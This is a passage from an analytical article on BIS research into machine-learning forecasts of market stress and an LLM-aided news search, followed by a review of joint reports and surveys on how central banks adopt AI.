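Unusually, a second network gives each of the 125 series a weight every day. The weights add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. The model divides all the weights by the largest and multiplies each series by the result. With three series weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first would stay unchanged and the others would shrink to 60% and 40% of their size. An analyst can see from the weights which series the forecast relies on. For details of this method, the paper cites an unpublished 2025 manuscript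 by Araujo alone.

High weights show where the network found a useful signal, but they do not identify causes. The weights often changed a good deal while the forecast stayed the same.

### Results from 2021 to 2024

Aquilina and colleagues trained the model on data up to the end of 2020 and tested it on the next three and a half years. The forecast rose before the banking turmoil of March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and UBS agreed to take over Credit Suisse, although none of the inputs came directly from the banking sector. The model also picked up signs of trouble before the crisis among British pension funds in September 2022. It missed the market stress at the start of the pandemic, which the authors attribute to the stress originating outside the financial system.

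The simple autoregression nevertheless had smaller errors, both over the whole test and on ten dates of known market stress. The paper describes the difference as small, but it was 39% of the standard deviation of the series being forecast.

They put more weight on another test, of whether the actual gaps rose and fell with the forecasts. The forecasts accounted for 53% of the variation in the outcome and remained informative when the authors added the autoregression's forecasts. This is the best evidence for the model, since the autoregression mostly carries today's value forward. But the test corrects the forecasts for their errors using the 2021–24 outcomes, which a supervisor in 2021 would not have had.

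That correction was large, since the outcome rose by an average of only 0.47 for each increase of 1 in the forecast. Together with the 53%, this implies that the forecasts varied about one and a half times as much as the outcomes. The forecasts also seem to have been too high on average, probably because the gaps were larger in the training years, when the typical daily figure was 0.014 yen, compared with 0.009 yen in the test.

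This weakens the authors' argument about false alarms. They observe that the forecast is less noisy than the autoregression and the actual series, and infer that a forecast of dysfunction is very likely to come true. But a smooth forecast can still rise too far. The paper sets no level at which the forecast would count as an alarm, so it doesn't count correct and false alarms. A supervisor would need those counts before acting on the model.

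The timing is also uncertain. In the test period, the forecasts correlated about as closely with conditions around the day they were made as with conditions three months later. The model may have picked up a slow rise and fall in market strain without being able to tell when an episode would occur.

Ten stress dates are few, and they represent only about six separate episodes, because three fall within four weeks in September and October 2022, two in March 2021 and two in March 2023. The authors acknowledge that they tested a single indicator. They chose the euro and yen because the gap is more volatile there than in other pairs, and argue that it represents market-wide conditions because such gaps have widened in past crises. That makes it a reasonable place to try the method, but it does not show that the same network would work for government bonds or money markets.

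### Searching the news for causes

When the network forecasts trouble, an analyst can give an LLM the names of the highest-weighted series and ask it to look for related news. Aquilina and colleagues tried this on the "Treasury Tantrum" of October 2023, when US government bond yields rose sharply. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,000 news items from the first half of July 2023 and named the series the network had flagged, which involved the Swiss franc, the Australian dollar and the Mexican peso. They asked it to identify, using only those articles, the three developments a supervisor should watch. The first on its list was disagreement about what the US Federal Reserve would do next, which the researchers link to the October episode.

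Aquilina and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro because they believed its training data ended in early 2023, but Google's page for the model gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, fifteen months after the episode. Its training data could therefore have included accounts of the tantrum, and an instruction to use only the articles does not guarantee that the model did so. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a way to check for this by asking the model about an outcome without giving it any information from the time. If the model still gives an answer, the answer must come from its training. Aquilina and colleagues do not report such a check.

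Even without hindsight, the example would prove little. Investors disagree about the Federal Reserve in most months, including months not followed by a crisis. The authors did not repeat the search without the network's clues or for a quiet period, so there is no way to tell how much the clues helped.

In a separate trial, they gave an LLM 200 to 300 news articles a day from just before the market turmoil of 5 August 2024. Its summary for 1 August included a warning that a stronger yen could force investors to unwind carry trades, in which they borrow cheaply in yen to invest elsewhere. The unwinding of these trades was central to the turmoil, but the yen was already moving sharply by 1 August, and the next day's summary did not mention carry trades in its three main points. The trial did not use the network's weights, and they present it as an illustration rather than a formal test.

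They also recommend LLMs as an aid to human judgement and warn against using them as autonomous forecasters, because LLMs produce text from statistical patterns, without dependable causal reasoning. The news search fits this advice, since an analyst can read the articles and reject a poor explanation.

Gelos, deputy head of the BIS's Monetary and Economic Department, presented the research at a conference in June 2025, before the paper came out, in *Using AI and Machine Learning to Monitor Financial Markets*. In a keynote speech at the Bank of Mexico that November, *Using machine learning to monitor financial markets* (Gelos, 2025), he said that the forecasts were "not very close" to the actual levels but correctly signalled rising stress. He added that the authors did not claim to have built "the ultimate stress forecasting model" and that they still searched the news by hand.

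Other presentations are less cautious. In their October 2025 policy brief, Aquilina and colleagues describe the LLM's finding as automatic and say that the network can reduce false alarms, but don't mention that the autoregression had smaller errors. Gelos and Andreas Schrimpf, the BIS's head of financial markets, also omit this comparison from their January 2026 article for the Systemic Risk Centre, though they warn of overfitting and heavy computing needs.

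They compared the paper with another BIS study, by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, which used random forests to forecast the risk of extreme conditions in three US markets. For severe stress in currency markets three months ahead, its forecasts had up to 27% lower losses than an autoregression, a simple benchmark. The two studies forecast different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. The random forests performed less well for US government bonds, especially at longer horizons.

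## Joint reports on AI in central banks

Since 2022, Araujo has also helped write reports on how central banks use AI. Most come from the workshops and surveys of the Irving Fisher Committee (IFC), and they mainly describe other people's projects.

The series contains at least six works, counting a report and its shorter or later versions as one. Bruno Tissot, who heads both the BIS's statistics work and the IFC's secretariat, co-wrote all six. Rafael Schmidt, head of IT in the BIS's Monetary and Economic Department, co-wrote five. Giuseppe Bruno and Juri Marcucci of the Bank of Italy worked on three, as did Olivier Sirello, a BIS statistician, and Adam Cap of the BIS worked on two. Leonardo Gambacorta and Sebastian Doerr, also of the BIS, each co-wrote one. One of the six, *Central banks experience in enhancing the access to and sharing of information*, by Araujo, Cap and colleagues, is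 mainly about sharing data.

### Early uses of machine learning

The first report came from an online workshop that the IFC and the Bank of Italy held in October 2021, with almost 500 participants. Araujo, Bruno, Marcucci, Schmidt and Tissot published their overview of the workshop a year later.

Many of the projects look for errors in data. The ECB, for example, compiles statistics on short-term interest rates from about 50,000 transactions that 47 banks report each day, too many to check by hand. One tool it tried, an isolation forest, picks a variable at random, splits the data in two at a random value, and repeats this until every transaction stands alone. Unusual transactions end up alone after very few splits.

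Suppose every interest rate lies between 3.8% and 4.0% except one that a bank mistakenly entered as 40%. A random cut between 3.8 and 40 has a 99% chance of landing above 4.0, which separates the error from all the other rates. Isolating an ordinary transaction takes many more cuts. The forest averages the number of cuts over many random trees, and a person can then check the transactions with the lowest averages. The method needs no examples of past errors, but it flags whatever is rare, including correct transactions.

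The Central Bank of Malaysia applied machine learning to the letters its supervisors send to banks. Experienced supervisors helped label about 5,000 sentences from old letters as neutral, cautious, concerned or forceful. A small language model trained on these labels rates the tone of sentences in new drafts, which helps supervisors keep it consistent across banks.

In one project, researchers at Hitotsubashi University and the Bank of Japan compared how well a random forest algorithm and professional credit analysts predicted which Japanese firms would close. The algorithm was generally more accurate, but the analysts could do better on firms with little data, perhaps because they knew things that were not in the accounts.

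Araujo later used some of the methods in his own research. The Bank of England and the ECB used affinity propagation, the algorithm later used to choose the donors for synthetic Brazil, to group 6,638 economic series before looking for anomalies in each group. The BIS checked about 3,000 daily market series with a long short-term memory network, the type used in the market-stress paper.

Araujo is the sole author of a box on transfer learning, in which an institution downloads a model that someone else has trained and adjusts it with a small amount of its own data. This saves central banks the cost of training large models and keeps them from building nearly identical ones. Araujo warns that central banks have to test these models for biases, because outside parties post many of them, and may have to replace their copies by hand when new versions come out. The box predates ChatGPT, and its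 example of a very large model is GPT-3, which OpenAI never released for download. Central banks that want the strongest models usually have to rent access to them, a problem the later reports discuss much more.

The second overview, *Data science in central banking* (Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, 2023), covers what a central bank needs for data science to work, such as shared data platforms and staff who understand both economics and code. Araujo, Schmidt, Sirello and Stratos Nikoloutsos wrote a box in favour of open-source software, which anyone can inspect, change and share. It is almost always free, and central banks can split the work of improving it. The Central Bank of Brazil, for instance, publishes code for the interfaces of its instant payment system, Pix.

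The box acknowledges that attackers can study public code too, and that a public project may need dedicated staff to maintain it. It concludes that the benefits outweigh these problems because more and more central banks are adopting open-source tools. That is weak evidence, since a central bank can adopt a free tool without knowing what it will cost to maintain. The stalled gingado library illustrates the maintenance problem.

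### Four areas of use

In the BIS Bulletin *Artificial intelligence in central banking*, Araujo, Doerr and colleagues (2024) find that central banks were early adopters of machine learning for statistics, macroeconomic analysis, payment system oversight and bank supervision. They describe the results as a considerable success. The bulletin's online annex gives examples from each area.

In statistics, the Deutsche Bundesbank and a German research centre tested isolation forests and other algorithms against outliers that people had found by hand. Experts reviewed the algorithms' suggestions, and their corrections improved the next round. The researchers also tested ways to explain why an algorithm had flagged a figure, because without a reason an expert has to start the check from scratch.

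The Bank of England built four linked neural networks to explain services inflation. Each network uses only the data relevant to one possible cause: past inflation, expectations, spare capacity in the economy or international prices, so economists can see how much each cause contributes to the prediction. In the networks' estimates, Britain's recent services inflation came mainly from higher input costs and slow price adjustment.

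The Bank of Korea fed the results of a traditional forecasting model and up-to-date economic data into a long short-term memory network. This produced significantly better forecasts, especially during the pandemic. Combining the two kinds of model might also have helped in the market-stress paper, where the network did worse than the autoregression.

To oversee payments, several central banks have tried autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a set of payments into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them:

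rebuilding error = size of the difference between actual and rebuilt payments

An autoencoder trained on ordinary payments reconstructs them well, so a large error suggests something unusual. Researchers at the Bank of Canada and De Nederlandsche Bank simulated a run in which customers withdrew large deposits over several days, and their autoencoder detected it. Another autoencoder, at the Central Bank of Ecuador, detected real problems, including disruptions at a major bank. The real cases are better evidence because a simulated run is only as realistic as its designers' assumptions. Araujo and colleagues do not report how often either system raised a false alarm.

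The main Brazilian example is ADAM, a system for supervising banks. Banks must set aside money, called provisions, for loans they expect to go bad, and ADAM is used to find borrowers for whom a bank has set aside too little. It uses about 300 pieces of data on each borrower to identify those likely to cause a loss of 100%, 70% or 50%. It can assess three million borrowers in a day, explain each prediction, and calculate how a correct provision would change the bank's capital ratio. ADAM was trained on almost 11,000 analyses by supervisors, so it imitates their judgement. The annex does not address whether it also predicts the losses that banks eventually suffer.

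The Bulletin argues that central banks should share knowledge and pool expertise to keep up with AI. The argument suits these examples because few other institutions oversee payment systems or supervise banks. A central bank can't expect to find many such tools on the market, but dozens of other central banks have the same tasks, and they can share methods and code even when their data are confidential. Araujo and Doerr discussed the findings, and the challenges AI may pose for central banks, in a podcast that the BIS (2024) released with the Bulletin.

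The examples are now several years old. Many of the language models in the annex are versions of BERT, which are far less capable than current LLMs. Information about the projects also came largely from the central banks themselves, which are more likely to present successes than failures.

### The 2024 survey

*Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey in which the IFC collected answers from 60 jurisdictions between September and November 2024. Nearly half the respondents were European. The five authors, who include Ricardo Villarreal of the Central Bank of Chile, also summarised the findings in a policy brief, *Implementation and governance of artificial intelligence in central banks*. Araujo and Schmidt's June 2025 journal article summarises them too.

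| Finding | Share of central banks |
|---|---|
| Used generative AI | 88% |
| Restricted the use of AI tools | 75% |
| Considered AI a high priority | 45% |
| Had a policy on the use of AI | 35% |
| Had several AI applications in regular operation | 25% |
| Had no AI projects, even in development | 12% |

Central banks mostly used generative AI to write text and code. The report's text gives 25% as the share of AI applications that reach full use, but the chart behind that figure counts central banks, not applications, so the survey doesn't show how many projects succeed.

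Since 75% restricted AI tools and only 35% had a policy, at least 40% restricted them before they had finished writing general rules. Some central banks block certain websites. Others allow staff to use AI on confidential information only in a separate, secure system, often without internet access.

Respondents expected the largest benefits in cyber security, research and statistics, and smaller ones in core policy work such as setting interest rates. Research and statistics already had many applications, but cyber security had few, which the paper attributes to possible shortages of staff and equipment.

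Almost half of the central banks surveyed planned to spend at least 5% of their budget on AI within three years. This is hard to reconcile with the report's own breakdown, in which about half of the central banks in emerging markets had such plans, compared with less than a quarter in advanced economies. The overall share could be almost half only if the great majority of respondents were in emerging markets. The classification is also unusual, because it counts every country outside a short list of advanced economies as an emerging market, including Britain, South Korea and Singapore.

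The greatest obstacles were a shortage of skills and difficulty managing risks. Respondents worried most about privacy and cyber security, followed by biased results and models that nobody can explain. The survey also covered dependence on suppliers, intellectual property, reputation and costs. The reports discuss risks to central banks and the financial system, but not AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), catastrophic risk or AI's effect on growth and employment across the economy.

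AI looks much less important in a survey published the following year by OMFIF, a think tank on central banking. According to *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025), 61% of central banks said that AI was not yet supporting their operations in any meaningful way. OMFIF asked a different question from the IFC. A central bank where a few people draft emails with a chatbot could truthfully tell the IFC that it uses generative AI and tell OMFIF that AI does not yet meaningfully support its operations.

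### Advice on governance, computing and data

Individual departments had developed about two thirds of the AI projects in the IFC survey on their own. Araujo and colleagues see advantages in this, because a department knows what it needs and can start quickly. But two departments may build the same tool without knowing it, and there may be no one responsible for checking the risks. The authors favour either a central unit or a common framework under which departments keep some of the responsibility. They also advise central banks to adapt their existing rules. For example, a bank that classifies documents by confidentiality can use the same classes to decide which documents staff may give to a chatbot.

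Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so the authors recommend using existing models. A central bank can run them on computers rented from a cloud provider, which avoids a large initial investment, but its data may then fall under another country's laws, and it has only a few big companies to choose from. In the survey, 35% of respondents used cloud services in their regular business, 39% used them only for tests, and 26% did not allow them. The alternative is to buy expensive chips and hire people to maintain them. To avoid depending on one supplier, the authors suggest building systems from separate parts that a central bank can replace one at a time. Most respondents already used both open and closed models.

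Their advice on data starts from the principle that even a good model gives poor answers if the data are poor. A monthly inflation rate of 0.5%, for instance, amounts to about 6% over a year, so an AI system that confuses monthly and annual figures can be badly wrong even when it has found the right number. They recommend SDMX, the data standard behind gingado, because its labels help to prevent such mistakes. The choice is sensible, but they are not neutral, since Schmidt and Tissot both hold senior positions in the organisation that runs SDMX and Araujo has worked to promote it through sdmx.io.

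### Generative AI in 2026

The next overview, *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, appeared in March 2026. It emphasizes retrieval-augmented generation, which gives an LLM access to a chosen set of documents. When a user asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the question, and the LLM writes an answer from both. The Bank of Italy and the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies used this method to help people navigate European rules on banks' liquidity.

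The LLM in such a system can still mix what it learned in training into its answers, so the authors' claim that the system answers exclusively from the chosen documents is too strong. The method does make errors easier to find, because the system can cite the passages it used and a person can read them.

They also describe AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. The ECB and the Bank of Thailand have tried using them to find statistics. If someone asks for last year's inflation in Germany and Thailand, one agent replaces "last year" with the actual year, and another splits the question into one for each country. A third writes the database requests that retrieve the figures. Other agents can check the result and write the answer.

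Araujo and colleagues say that agents work well in simple workflows with separate steps, and that people need to test and supervise them closely. The first point relies on 2024 guidance and is already dated, as agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Central banks still need to supervise agents because they have to answer for the figures they publish.

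The overview also reports some less favourable results. When the Bank of Italy compared AI summaries of its Economic Bulletin with human ones, highly educated readers who knew the publication well tended to prefer the human versions. Bank Indonesia found that established methods such as random forests were well suited to analysing external debt, even compared with newer techniques.

Two of the risks in the overview received less attention in the earlier reports. Staff who rely too much on AI may lose the expertise they need to notice its mistakes. If many financial institutions use the same few models, they may receive similar advice and make the same trades at the same time, which could turn a fall in prices into a crisis. More central banks running their own models would reduce the second risk only if those models differed from one another.

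In a shorter policy brief with the same title, Araujo, Bruno and colleagues set four priorities: governance and resources, skills and equipment, good data, and cooperation. These largely repeat the advice from 2025. Central banks had made progress on governance and resources. Preliminary results from an IFC survey in early 2026 indicated that most had recommendations on the use of AI, compared with about a third that had a policy in 2024. Skills and suitable IT systems were still hard to obtain.

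The *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), a survey by the trade publication Central Banking, also points to growing use of AI. Economics departments rated its impact at an average of three out of five, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024. The IFC published its next full report on AI, *AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026), on 28 October 2026. The report again describes strong interest in AI across a wide range of central bank activities. Its listed author, Juan Pablo Cova, had commented on the 2025 report.
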